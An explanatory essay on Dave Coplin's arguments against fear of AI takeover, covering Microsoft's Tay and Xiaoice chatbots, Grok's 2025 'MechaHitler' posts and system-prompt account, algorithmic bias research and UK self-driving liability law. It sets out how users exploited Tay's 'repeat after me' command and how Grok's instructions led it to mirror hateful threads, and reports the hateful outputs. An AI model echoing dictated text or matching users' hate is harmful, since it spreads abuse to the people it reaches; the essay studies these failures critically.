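# Dave Coplin on fears of hostile AI and human responsibility

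## Dave Coplin's case against fear of AI takeover

Dave Coplin is a writer and speaker on technology who worked for Microsoft in the UK until 2017, in his later years there as Chief Envisioning Officer. In talks, interviews and evidence to Parliament, he has argued that people worry too much about machines taking over and too little about who builds them. Most of his recorded comments on this date from 2016, when most people took artificial intelligence (AI) to mean a voice assistant on a phone or a program that played board games. AI is software that does tasks people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation or recognising a face. An algorithm is the series of steps such software follows to turn its input into output.

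Coplin joined Microsoft in 2005 after more than a decade in IT, according to Emerj's *Why is AI Today’s “Most Important” Technology?*, and he made up the job title himself. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of a hearing on robotics and AI on 28 June that year, has his account of why. Jim Dowd, an MP on the committee, asked what a chief envisioning officer was. Coplin replied that he had grown fed up with an industry that talked about technology and ignored the people using it. He wanted a post in which he could ask what human beings should be able to do in future, and only then what technology and policy they would need. A job about the future of humanity, he added, deserved a slightly pompous title. (He also told WARC, a marketing information service, that he had always promised his mother he would be a CEO.)

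His first book, *Business Reimagined* (2013), made a case for flexible and collaborative working. The second, *The Rise of the Humans* (2014), is about information overload, though its title sounds like a reply to a robot uprising. In *ResearchNext*, a talk on the book's theme, Coplin granted that "it feels like the machines are taking over". He meant that they were taking over people's attention, and he compared computers to firehoses, pouring out so much data that nobody could get on with meaningful work. He wanted people to treat the data as an opportunity and change how they used their devices. This is sensible advice about email, but whether it applies to machines that might take something other than attention is a separate question, and the book's title somewhat obscures the difference.

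On leaving Microsoft Coplin founded The Envisioners, a consultancy, which Speakers Associates' *Dave Coplin* dates to 2017.

### Two meanings of "killer robot"

The phrase "killer robot" literally means an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without a human decision each time, but it also covers the sentient, malevolent humanoids of films. People who fear hostile AI may have either in mind. An autonomous weapon doesn't need wishes of its own or great intelligence. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told Intagliata in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, "We are not talking about Terminator", and pointed to much simpler technologies already under development. Robohub's *Killer robots will be nothing like the movies show* also distinguishes real weapons from film robots.

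The other sense is an AI that turns on humanity, with or without a robot body. People who take this possibility seriously usually talk about superintelligence, an AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A treaty against autonomous weapons could succeed completely without addressing this worry.

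Coplin objects to something less specific than either, the humans-versus-machines framing, which treats AI as a contest in which machines defeat, replace or rule people. He argues instead for augmentation, the use of technology to extend what people can do rather than replace them. In his two reported talks of 2016, he doesn't mention killer robots or answer the argument about superintelligence by name.

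### The two talks of spring 2016

Coplin gave the first talk at Advertising Week Europe, a trade conference in London. Trotman's *Fears that robots will take over are holding back technology* quotes him as saying that a lack of trust in intelligent machines, including fear of being "taken over" by technology, was "a major barrier to close relationships forming between technology and humans". Coplin said AI could not work without such relationships. He did not explain why, but it is probably because an assistant learns what its user wants from what the user tells it and lets it do, and a distrustful user will tell it little and let it do little. He thought the partnership was worth having because AI brought power and accuracy, while people brought creativity and emotion.

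Coplin's answer to anyone afraid of losing control was "The humans choose." In his view, software would act on a person's behalf if that person wanted it to, for instance by doing a painful task so they had time for things they cared about more.

Trotman's headline and opening are stronger than anything Coplin is quoted as saying. Trotman writes of robots taking over the human race, while Coplin, as quoted, spoke of being taken over by technology and treated that as one kind of mistrust among others. His description covers people who fear extinction as well as people who don't want a phone to read their diary.

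Trotman was also writing for Microsoft's own UK news site. The article links the talk to the chatbots Microsoft had just launched and to chief executive Satya Nadella's plan for "conversation as a platform", in which people would get things done by talking to software. In an interview with EM360, a technology news site, Coplin said that AI was the biggest technology for Microsoft in particular, and that the company's biggest challenge was getting people to change their behaviour. Microsoft's plan depended on the public trusting its software, so fear of AI was, among other things, a sales problem for Coplin's employer. That doesn't make his claim about the fear false, but he offered no figures for it in the reported talk, and an unsupported claim from an interested party deserves less weight.

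Coplin's remarks at the London AI conference in early May are harder to dismiss as marketing. He told an audience of business leaders that AI was the most important technology anybody was working on, Business Insider's *Microsoft exec* reported, and then complained of an "endless cycle of pointless rhetoric about humans vs machines". In his summary of that rhetoric, machines could beat people at chess, at *Jeopardy!* and now at Go, and next they were going to steal everyone's jobs. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Coplin objected that nobody had ever judged technology this way before, and said that it existed to support people and extend what they could do.

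In the same talk he asked "whether the right people are making these algorithms", and what biases those people and their companies would bring to the work. This problem is usually called algorithmic bias, a systematic slant in a system's results that comes from its makers, its data or its design. Coplin included Microsoft among the companies in question, saying, "We're all at it". At the Commons hearing in June he went further and asked for accountability for algorithms, which means holding the people who make an AI system answerable for what it does. This request suggests that he had more than sales in mind, since a sales pitch would only have needed to address trust.

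Coplin's own examples were three games and the job market. Business Insider's reporter added the warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the pairing makes it easy to read "pointless rhetoric" as Coplin's verdict on them.

### What Coplin has said since

Coplin's fullest later statement is an undated piece for New Digital Age's *My Digital Hero*, written after he left Microsoft. Its tone is sharper. He blames the media and popular culture for "biased, unrealistic rhetoric" that has left society "more fearful than hopeful" about digital technology, and he asks for evangelists who will not pander to fears of misuse. He accepts that the risks are real, and he admires people in the industry who see the potential for accidental or deliberate misuse and design around it. The piece omits the question he raised in London about who writes the algorithms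 and with what biases, perhaps because the editors had asked him to name a hero.

In an interview with the agency Champions Speakers from about 2021, Coplin called AI "the only show in town" and described it as software that works on patterns, so it can do the patterned parts of a job like accountancy. He said people would gain free time and their success would depend on how they used it, but the interview did not cover AI takeover.

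A search for talks, posts or interviews by Coplin from 2023 to 2026 found nothing dated in which he discusses the fear of AI or the argument for existential risk. The available material comes from agencies that sell his appearances. DBA Speakers' *Dave Coplin* (2025) advertises him as an authority on the effects of generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. London Speaker Bureau's *Dave Coplin* lists a talk with the same title as the 2014 book, advertised as help in "a generative AI world".

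In June 2016 Coplin told MPs that the way forward was "not about massive disruption in the workforce". According to the Bureau's description of his current talk, a shift "even more disruptive to society and our economy" will automate many present tasks, affect every role and produce winners and losers. The losers are organisations that merely automate what they already do, and they lose to other organisations, not to machines. The description still doesn't set humans against machines, but the earlier reassurance about jobs is gone. Promotional copy is weak evidence of what Coplin thinks, however. There is no sign that he has changed his mind about takeover, but there is little evidence of his current view either way.

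### Has fear slowed adoption?

Coplin argues that fear slows the adoption of AI, that talk of humans versus machines hides better questions, and that the way people use AI reflects people, not machines. He tends not to separate these claims, but a reader can accept any one and reject the others.

The claim about adoption is the easiest to check against events. More than a billion people now use AI, so any fear of it has not prevented use on that scale.

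Coplin told the Commons committee that unless the conversation about AI began from optimism, he worried about a downward spiral of distrust that would end with society turning the technology off. In his piece for New Digital Age, he judged that society had become more fearful than hopeful, yet it has not turned the technology off. This counts heavily against his warning, which was the strongest thing he said on the subject.

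A milder version of Coplin's claim could still be true, because a count of users doesn't show how many more people would use AI if they were less afraid. Coplin was also talking about close relationships with AI, which such a count doesn't measure. Letting a chatbot spend money or answer letters takes much more trust than asking it for a recipe, and fear may well stop people from doing so. To find out, a researcher would have to compare what worried and unworried people let AI do when they have similar jobs and similar access to it.

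Coplin himself gave a reason to think fear matters less than he had supposed. In the Champions Speakers interview, he recalled that office workers had ignored video calls for years, many because technology made them nervous. When the pandemic forced people to try them, they discovered that it was "not that bad". If AI spreads in the same way, people will become comfortable with it by using it, and more films about hostile robots will make little difference. The parallel is limited because a good video call is evidence that video calls work, but a pleasant hour with a chatbot is hardly evidence about whether a far more capable successor would be safe. So people may well grow used to AI and still worry about where it is heading.

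### What the framing hides

Coplin has argued twice that the way people frame AI draws attention away from more important subjects, but the two versions of his argument lead to different priorities. In London, he said the neglected subject was the makers of AI and their biases. In the Commons nearly two months later, Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, opened by asking whether AI would eliminate jobs. Coplin said he worried about this line of questioning because a conversation about humans versus machines "sets us off on the wrong foot". If the conversation starts from augmentation, he said, it moves quickly away from regulating robots and AI and towards the supply of skilled people.

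In the same hearing, Coplin asked for more training and less talk of regulation, which would suit Microsoft, and for accountability for algorithms, which would constrain it. His objection to framing AI as a takeover threat is no basis for choosing between them.

Coplin also did not show that talk of hostile AI crowds out discussion of other concerns about AI. The hearing itself is a small counterexample. In one afternoon the committee asked about jobs, checking that learning systems still work as intended, who is responsible when a driverless car crashes, and AI weapons. His complaint is more plausible for newspapers and films, because a story needs a villain and a hostile AI fits that role better than a biased dataset.

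Other witnesses partly supported Coplin on jobs. Angus Knowles-Cutler of the consultancy Deloitte also thought it was a mistake to picture a human against a robot, because machines take over tasks within jobs. He had found that work that took him twelve hours in 1985, using microfiches and a hand calculator, took a graduate colleague 40 minutes the year before the hearing. His industry had grown in the meantime. Deloitte estimated that technology had destroyed about 800,000 UK jobs in 15 years and helped to create some 3.5 million.

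But Michael Osborne, who researched machine learning at Oxford, pointed out that a machine can eliminate a job without doing every task in it. Word-processing software got rid of the typing pool even though it could not make coffee or chat with colleagues. The same software augmented managers, who could now type their own letters, and replaced typists, so augmentation and replacement can happen together. Typists at the time had good reason to ask whether the machine would take their jobs. Osborne did expect new occupations to appear, but he worried that they might pay less than the old ones.

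### Whose choices?

Coplin's position gets most of its moral weight from his claim, made in London, that the way people choose to use AI "is a reflection of humans, the people, not the machines ...". As a remark about tools, this is hard to dispute, and it usefully implies that nobody can blame the software.

It is less clear which humans he means. At Advertising Week, the human who chooses is the customer, who decides when to let an assistant act. In London, it is also the programmer and the company, whose choices are built in before the customer uses the assistant. The customer's freedom to choose matters less if the maker has already settled the important things, and Coplin himself pointed out how little anyone knew about those decisions.

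The slogan "The humans choose" can be read as a description of how things are or as a claim about how they ought to be. As a description, it depends on what the machines can do. Coplin told the committee that even the term "artificial intelligence" was "bogus at this point", because the systems merely processed information against an established pattern. If so, only humans could do the choosing. But "at this point" limits the description to the machines of 2016, and people who worry about superintelligence are worried about later machines and whether humans would still be able to choose. They could readily agree that humans ought to choose.

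Even with the machines of 2016, the human choices behind their behavior were hard to sort out. Weeks before the Advertising Week talk, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after 16 hours because members of the public had taught it to repeat abuse and the company had not thought to stop them.

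## The failure of Microsoft's Tay chatbot

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company wanted it to chat like an American aged 18 to 24. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that the developers had built Tay from public data and material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. This gave Tay a basic grasp of language. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Microsoft expected Tay to learn the rest from the public by finding patterns in what people wrote to it and imitating them in later conversations.

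Coplin told the Commons committee in June that Microsoft wanted the experiment to answer a technical question, whether it could make software that conversed with people, and a social one, what a society would do with it.

Within hours of its launch, Tay was tweeting Holocaust denial, calls for genocide and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. By then it had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). A week later the company switched it back on by accident during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second, and Microsoft took it down again.

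### "Repeat after me"

Many of Tay's worst tweets came from users telling it to "repeat after me", which made it tweet back whatever they typed next. At the hearing, Jim Dowd asked Coplin whether Microsoft had built this function in or Tay had learned it. Coplin called it "a blend of both things" and said that AI learns by repetition, so people had been training Tay to say the wrong things.

Two bloggers who examined the tweets at the time thought training had little to do with it. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, compiled a timeline in Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan started a thread about Tay at 11:00 on launch day and baited it for almost six hours with little effect. At about 16:50 someone discovered the command by accident, and instructions for using it appeared on 4chan five minutes later. Thomas first assumed that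 the dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim the same day after looking for examples and finding none. Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), reported that he had gone through tens of thousands of tweets and found that almost all the objectionable ones had been dictated. People then posted screenshots of only Tay's replies, which made it look as if the bot had come up with the words.

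Thomas guessed that the command was a hand-written rule left over from early development, when only engineers were talking to Tay and needed a quick way to feed it text. He had no access to the code and admitted he might be wrong. Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed News, interviewed for WCLK's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), also said Microsoft had programmed the function, but described it as a game for users.

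Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive replies. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* discusses an exchange in which Tay, asked whether the Holocaust had happened, replied that it was made up. Tay made a crude sexual remark about Taylor Swift to MIT Technology Review's reporter, who had only doubted that it could summarise an encyclopedia entry. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this reply as language Tay had absorbed from trolls. Thomas thought it was an ordinary failure of a program that joins related words without accounting for how they are related, and the sentence looks more like that than like something a troll would bother to teach. Tay's original training data could also have produced replies of this kind.

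Coplin's "blend" was probably right about the tweets as a whole, but it was misleading about the function Dowd had asked about. If Microsoft's own engineers wrote the rule and nobody removed it, the worst of the episode came from an ordinary lapse in software testing, which the public found and exploited.

### How Coplin divided the blame

Coplin compared Tay to a small boy whose teenage sibling teaches him bad words to say at the dinner table. As small boys do, he repeats them without knowing what they mean. The users correspond to the teenager, and Microsoft presumably to the parent who left the two of them alone. Coplin said Tay was "kind of doing what it was supposed to", but Microsoft had not built in the controls to tell it that there are things you don't say.

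Coplin criticised the users for tricking Tay into saying terrible things, and said he was "slightly depressed by humanity". He was milder about Microsoft, but said it had been "a bit too naive" and should have foreseen that people would want to be "naughty" with the bot. He said he would do exactly the same thing again, except that he would add filters so that people could still make Tay look foolish but could not make it hurtful.

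Dowd objected that Microsoft employed some of the smartest people in the world and asked whether none of them had seen this coming. Coplin answered that a computer scientist absorbed in making a machine converse doesn't "for a minute think" that anybody would want to pervert it. When Dowd questioned this, Coplin maintained that "a good computer scientist" would not think of it.

This is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft had already published. In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company wrote that it had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and prepared for many types of abuse, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which it took full responsibility. Outsiders also found evidence of the filters. Thomas found what looked like a rule against trolling about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in the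 video-game world, and other observers noticed that Tay gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. Somebody at Microsoft had plainly thought about trolls and picked certain subjects to protect, but this did not stop Tay from denying the Holocaust.

The apology therefore undercuts Coplin's defence of his colleagues as innocents, but supports his broader argument that people are responsible for what AI does. A list of forbidden subjects is a clear example of human choice in software.

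Coplin also defended Tay as a research project that had not gone through "the same rigour as a product". But Microsoft had opened it to anyone with a Twitter account, and the people it insulted had not volunteered for research. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2017) argued almost the opposite of Coplin, that developers have a greater duty of care than usual when their software changes itself in response to the public. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online abuse, had made a similar complaint on Twitter at the time, saying that designers in 2016 should be asking how somebody could use their work to hurt people.

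The press mostly criticised Tay's users. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) remarked on how little of the coverage discussed the people who had designed Tay. The institute raised Coplin's question about makers three months before he asked MPs to hold them accountable, even though it is best known for its concern with existential risk, which supposedly distracts people from such questions.

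Dowd's last point to Coplin was that all this was processing without understanding. Coplin agreed that there was "no intelligence" in it, which was why he called the term "artificial intelligence" bogus. This seems a fair description of Tay. The Gervais reply is what one would expect from a program that had processed "Hitler", "totalitarianism" and "atheism" in similar contexts without understanding any of them. Blaming Tay would also be silly, since a program that doesn't understand the Holocaust can't hold a view about it. Coplin's remark is less reassuring about safety, because Tay's lack of understanding did nothing to limit the damage and was part of the reason it could not tell a joke from a call for genocide.

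### The contrast with Xiaoice

Microsoft had launched an earlier chatbot, Xiaoice, in China in 2014. Coplin told the committee that it had held more than 40 million conversations with Chinese teenagers about celebrities and gossip, and that "not once" had anyone bullied it into misbehaving. According to Microsoft's apology, 40 million people used Xiaoice, which is a much larger claim. Since the two chatbots used very similar technology, Coplin attributed the difference to society, and Tay's failure to the people who talked to it.

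That inference assumes that the two bots differed only in their users, which probably wasn't true. In November 2016, five months after the hearing, journalists reported that Xiaoice dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and about a nickname for President Xi Jinping. To one message that mentioned toppling the Communist Party, it replied, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you’d take a screengrab." *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reports that Microsoft acknowledged the filtering but would not say whether it chose the topics for political reasons. Nobody has shown that the same filters were running in June. If they were, Coplin was comparing a heavily filtered chatbot with a lightly filtered one and attributing the difference to the manners of Chinese teenagers. The Chinese government also polices online speech, which would discourage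 some kinds of mischief by those teenagers whatever the software did.

Xiaoice's clean record ended in the summer of 2017, when the Chinese company Tencent removed a version of it, called XiaoBing, from its messaging service QQ. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017), citing the Financial Times, reported that XiaoBing had told a user its "China dream is to go to America". Tencent removed another bot, BabyQ, at the same time for answering that it did not love the Communist Party. In a statement quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*, Tencent said that independent companies supplied the bots and that the service would resume "after improvements".

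Most people outside China would see nothing wrong with a chatbot saying it dreams of America, so this was a much smaller offence than Tay's. For its operator, though, it was the same kind of failure, because the bot said something the operator badly wanted it not to say. It happened in the society Coplin had held up as the good example, and the bot's maker was already filtering it.

### Grok, nine years later

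Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to anyone who tags it on Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted, and called itself "MechaHitler". The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group that had defended Musk earlier that year, called the update behind the posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

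xAI published an apology and a technical account later that week, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, a change to code outside the language model had accidentally added a set of old, discarded instructions to the ones Grok was following. A chatbot of this kind reads a block of standing instructions, its system prompt, before it reads what the user has written. To find out which lines had done the damage, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which means taking parts out and watching whether the behaviour changes.

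xAI blamed three instructions: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, and that it should answer like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said that together these led Grok to put matching the thread ahead of responding responsibly, so when users had already written something hateful, Grok's replies were hateful too. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

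The company disabled Grok on X at 3:13 pm on 8 July, according to the copy of its statement on the web page *Groks instructies*. The bad update had been live for 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay was.

Some things had improved since 2016. Microsoft never publicly named the vulnerability in Tay, and outsiders had to work it out from old tweets, whereas xAI quoted the offending lines and promised to publish the bot's new prompt. xAI also described far more testing than Microsoft had. Its staff test each new model alone and again after connecting it to X, and their tests include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, but none of this caught the update. The remedies xAI listed included new pre-release processes, which suggests that a change to the surrounding code could reach the public without passing the tests required of a new model.

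xAI's disclosure was also less complete than it looked. PolitiFact noted that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The company left this change out of its account, which focuses on the accident. The change may have done no harm, but a reader who has only xAI's word for the ablations can't rule out that it contributed, and xAI had an obvious interest in blaming discarded code rather than a policy its owner had been promoting.

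The screening of posts before publication had not improved. On the evening of the shutdown, xAI said in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) that since learning of the content it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Any earlier check had not worked. Coplin had told MPs nine years earlier that this screening was the one thing he would change about Tay.

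A smaller fault followed within days. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the jokes about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". To fix this, xAI instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its identity, and the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the instruction. Willison had also noticed that the prompts xAI had previously published did not include the line about offending the politically correct, so no one could have predicted the problem by reading them.

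### Choices nobody thought through

Coplin's claim that people are behind what AI does holds up well in both cases. Somebody at Microsoft chose to release Tay on Twitter and decided which subjects to protect, and somebody at xAI once wrote the line about giving offence. There is no sign that either company wanted its chatbot to praise Hitler, and the people who made these choices did not expect the results. Holding them accountable, as Coplin proposed at the same hearing, would give them a reason to check more carefully before release, but that only helps if more careful checks would have found the problem.

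A tester who typed "repeat after me" followed by a slur would surely have found Tay's fault in under a minute. MIT Technology Review wrote the day after the launch that the outcome "should surprise nobody at Microsoft". Tay is therefore rather weak evidence that learning systems surprise even careful developers, and weaker still if Thomas and Ottenheimer are right that learning had little to do with the failure.

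Grok is better evidence than Tay. xAI's engineers could read every instruction they had given it, but they still had to run experiments to discover which ones mattered. Anyone might have been wary of the line about offending people, but "keep it engaging" seems like an ordinary instruction. Grok 4 giving its surname as Hitler is a clearer example, since nobody at xAI had written anything that connected the two. The model gave that answer because it lacked information about itself, had a search tool, and had been the subject of a week of bad publicity. Only an unusually imaginative tester would have foreseen that combination.

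People who worry about much more capable systems start from this kind of failure, in which skilled developers don't foresee what their own system will do. Coplin's remedy for Tay wouldn't prevent it, because developers can only write filters for dangers they have thought of. The argument about superintelligence also depends on there being a system that its makers couldn't switch off, whereas Tay and Grok stopped posting when their makers switched them off.

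## Responsibility and bias in tea-making, search engines and driverless cars

Jim Dowd had brought up Tay. Later in the session, Coplin gave MPs three examples of his own, about search engines, driverless cars and cups of tea, to show that whatever a machine does results from people's decisions.

### Search suggestions

Chris Green, the MP for Bolton West, asked who should check the controls of driverless cars. He could imagine manufacturers competing over how fast their cars crossed the City of London and accepting more risk to win. He also reminded the witnesses of Volkswagen, which had programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Coplin replied with a story about Bing, the Microsoft search engine he used to work on.

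Coplin told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a search engine compares what someone is typing with billions of other queries and suggests the most probable ending. He said people had asked Bing a few years earlier for painless ways to commit suicide and, more recently, how to join ISIS. Answering the question about suicide was legal, he said, but problematic. He did not know whether it was wrong to answer the question about ISIS, or even to ask it, and said he could not determine this from "a technology company perspective". He said society would have to discuss what it wanted the answers to be.

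Coplin was right that engineers have no special authority on such questions. But even returning an empty page is a decision about what a suicidal person should see, so Microsoft had to settle on a policy whether or not society had discussed the question. Coplin also had not answered Green, who was asking about companies that know the right thing to do but have a commercial reason not to do it.

### The car that must hit somebody

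Coplin then turned to what he called the classic theoretical example, a driverless car that can't avoid crashing into one of two groups of people, and asked how the algorithm decides. He saw the dilemma as a reason to drop the "us versus them" mentality and start on the legal and ethical work. The government, he said, would have to set a baseline of what was legal.

Nicola Blackwood, who was chairing, was not persuaded that the dilemma had much to do with AI, since a human driver would have to make the same choice. "The only difference is that it is perfectly clear who is responsible," she said. With an AI, she could not tell whether Coplin wanted to trace responsibility back to the programmer or to the person in charge of the system. If that person lacked the skill to understand the program, she did not see how anyone could hold them responsible for an impossible decision.

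Her objection is more useful than the example, because few drivers will ever have to choose between two groups of pedestrians, but after every crash somebody has to decide who was responsible.

### Coplin's remedies

Coplin replied that he could offer "building blocks", which would give people the tools to solve the problem but would not solve it themselves. He said algorithms must be transparent, so that a person can inspect the pattern or rules that led to an outcome, and the people who make an AI must answer for that outcome. Companies must also work on bias, and he thought diversity and the right internal processes were much of the answer. Earlier in the session he had said that the technology industry, government, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and the people who use the services should work out regulation together. He had also asked government for a "safety net" that would let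 people hold developers to account.

These requests are vague. Coplin did not say what penalty a maker should face, or whether it should be held responsible for outcomes nobody could have foreseen. A conversation among four parties also needs someone to settle disagreements.

### Who wrote the recipe?

To explain bias, Coplin asked the committee to imagine commissioning an algorithm for making tea. A British author would warm the pot, scald the tea bags with boiling water, leave the pot to stew for a few minutes and pour the tea into a warm cup. A North American would serve a cup of lukewarm water with the bag and the milk already in it. Coplin called both valid cups of tea, but he argued that whoever drinks the tea needs to know who wrote the algorithm, because the author affects the result.

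This works well for a program that somebody writes by hand. The author's habits are in the instructions, so hiring a British programmer would fix the tea, and so would changing the line that sets the water temperature, which anyone who can read code can find.

A trained model is different because nobody writes the recipe. Engineers collect many descriptions of tea-making, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers (billions of them in a large language model), until the model predicts those descriptions well. Suppose that 80 of every 100 descriptions use lukewarm water. A model that has learned the data accurately will give lukewarm water a probability of about 80%. If the software then always picks the most likely option, it will serve lukewarm tea every time, and the method used by the British minority in the data will never appear in the output. This could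 happen even if every engineer on the project were British. An inspector could not find a line of code responsible for the preference, because it is usually spread across many parameters that also do other things.

The engineers still chose which descriptions to collect and how the software should pick among the options, so Coplin can fairly hold them responsible. But his remedy of diverse teams would help less than the tea example suggests. A mixed team is perhaps more likely to notice the problem, but only if someone on it tastes the tea.

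Coplin's own search example already showed this. Bing's suggestions came from what the public had typed, as did much of what Tay repeated. Bing could make these suggestions even if none of its programmers shared the public's interests. This is hard to reconcile with Coplin's statement to the committee that every algorithm contains all the biases of "the humans who created it".

### Whether anyone can check

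Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, had told the committee earlier that afternoon, with Coplin listening, that trained models were difficult to interpret. Tania Mathias MP had asked how anyone could verify that a system that learns was still working as its makers intended, which she called "the Hollywood question". Osborne rejected that label and said the question was critical for his field. He said researchers had concentrated on slightly better performance at well-defined tasks, such as classifying images, and had treated interpreting the resulting algorithms as a secondary goal. He was optimistic that verification would come. But he described himself as a critic of deep learning, the technique of training networks with many layers of parameters, because he thought it made verification harder than some alternatives did.

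Rose Luckin of University College London added that some AI systems in education already showed teachers and learners how and why they had reached a decision. So Coplin's demand for rules a person could inspect was realistic in 2016 for some kinds of software, but much less so for deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots.

Blackwood said that accountability and transparency would require methods of verification that could cope with systems that go on learning, and people able to understand the results. She asked Coplin how far Microsoft had got. He said that it was not an area he was "that familiar with in terms of the specifics".

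Coplin had just told MPs that algorithms must be transparent, but he could not tell them whether his own company knew how to make them so. His job is to talk about the future of humanity, so he can be excused for not knowing the state of research on software verification. Still, this gap weakens his remedies more than anything else in his evidence.

### Measuring bias from outside

Researchers who can't read a model's rules can still test its answers. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted two methods from psychology. The first was the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people connect two ideas. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to pair each with one of two groups, or with names typical of those groups, then measured how far the pairings followed a stereotype. In the second, they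 asked the model to decide between two people, because psychologists have found that comparisons reveal prejudice that separate ratings can hide.

Researchers tested eight AI models that developers had trained to avoid prejudiced answers, looking for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Stereotyped associations were widespread, such as those between race and criminality and between gender and science, even though the models appeared unbiased on standard tests.

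A forced choice probably makes the bias look larger than it would in ordinary use, where a model can decline to pair anybody with anything. Developers have also replaced these eight models since, so the results are a poor guide to how biased the models of late 2026 are. But they are good evidence that a company can try to remove bias, pass the usual checks and still leave some behind. This matters for Coplin's proposal because the right intentions, or the right people, would not have been enough to find the remaining bias.

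### What the committee recommended

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, quotes Coplin on transparency, bias and accountability, and adds better examples than his. On transparency, the committee describes a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, so strange that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and nobody could fully explain it. That matters little in a board game, but the committee points out that patients may want a clear justification before they accept treatment that an algorithm recommends.

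On bias, the MPs cited Google's photo app, which had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada, two researchers at the University of Nottingham, also gave evidence that any system that learns from data can pick up bias from the choice of that data. The tea example leaves out this part of the problem. On accountability, the Law Society had warned that judges can develop the law only after something has gone wrong, which is expensive and stressful for the people affected.

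The committee recommended very little on any of the three. It thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" and listed transparency, bias and accountability among the issues that needed monitoring. Its main proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would establish principles, advise the government on any regulation and run a public dialogue. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers, along with people from industry, NGOs and the public. The proposal was close to the conversation Coplin had asked for, but it did not answer Blackwood's question about the programmer and the user.

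### Who answers for a self-driving car

Parliament answered that question for self-driving cars eight years later. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each car that ministers authorise to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", in practice a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. A public register will record which company that is, so buyers will at least be able to check. The safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers".

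Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the "user-in-charge", the person in the driver's seat who is in a position to control the car but isn't doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on.

Suppose a woman switches on such a feature on a motorway, in conditions the authorisation covers, and starts reading a novel. The car fails to detect a stationary van and hits it, badly injuring the van driver. If a human had been driving, the police would probably consider a charge of careless or dangerous driving. She has committed no such offence, because a user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives. She would still be breaking the law if she were drunk or had no licence, and she would lose her immunity if she had tampered with the equipment to make the feature work somewhere it shouldn't.

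The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the insurer compensates the van driver under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. He does not have to wait for anyone to work out why the software missed his van.

If the car committed a traffic infraction, ministers can order the company to take steps to prevent a repeat and to compensate road users for their losses. They can also suspend or withdraw the authorisation. An authorisation may cover every car of a type, so one crash could in principle stop them all from driving themselves, whereas no court can ban a whole group of human drivers because one of them crashed.

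If the company has misled the government about safety, the penalty can include prison. Suppose its engineers knew the cars sometimes missed stationary vans, and the company left this out of information it had to provide. The maximum sentence for that offence is five years, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of crash that then killed or seriously injured someone. A senior manager who agreed to the omission is also guilty of the basic offence. The Act therefore addresses Green's worry about another Volkswagen much more firmly than Coplin did.

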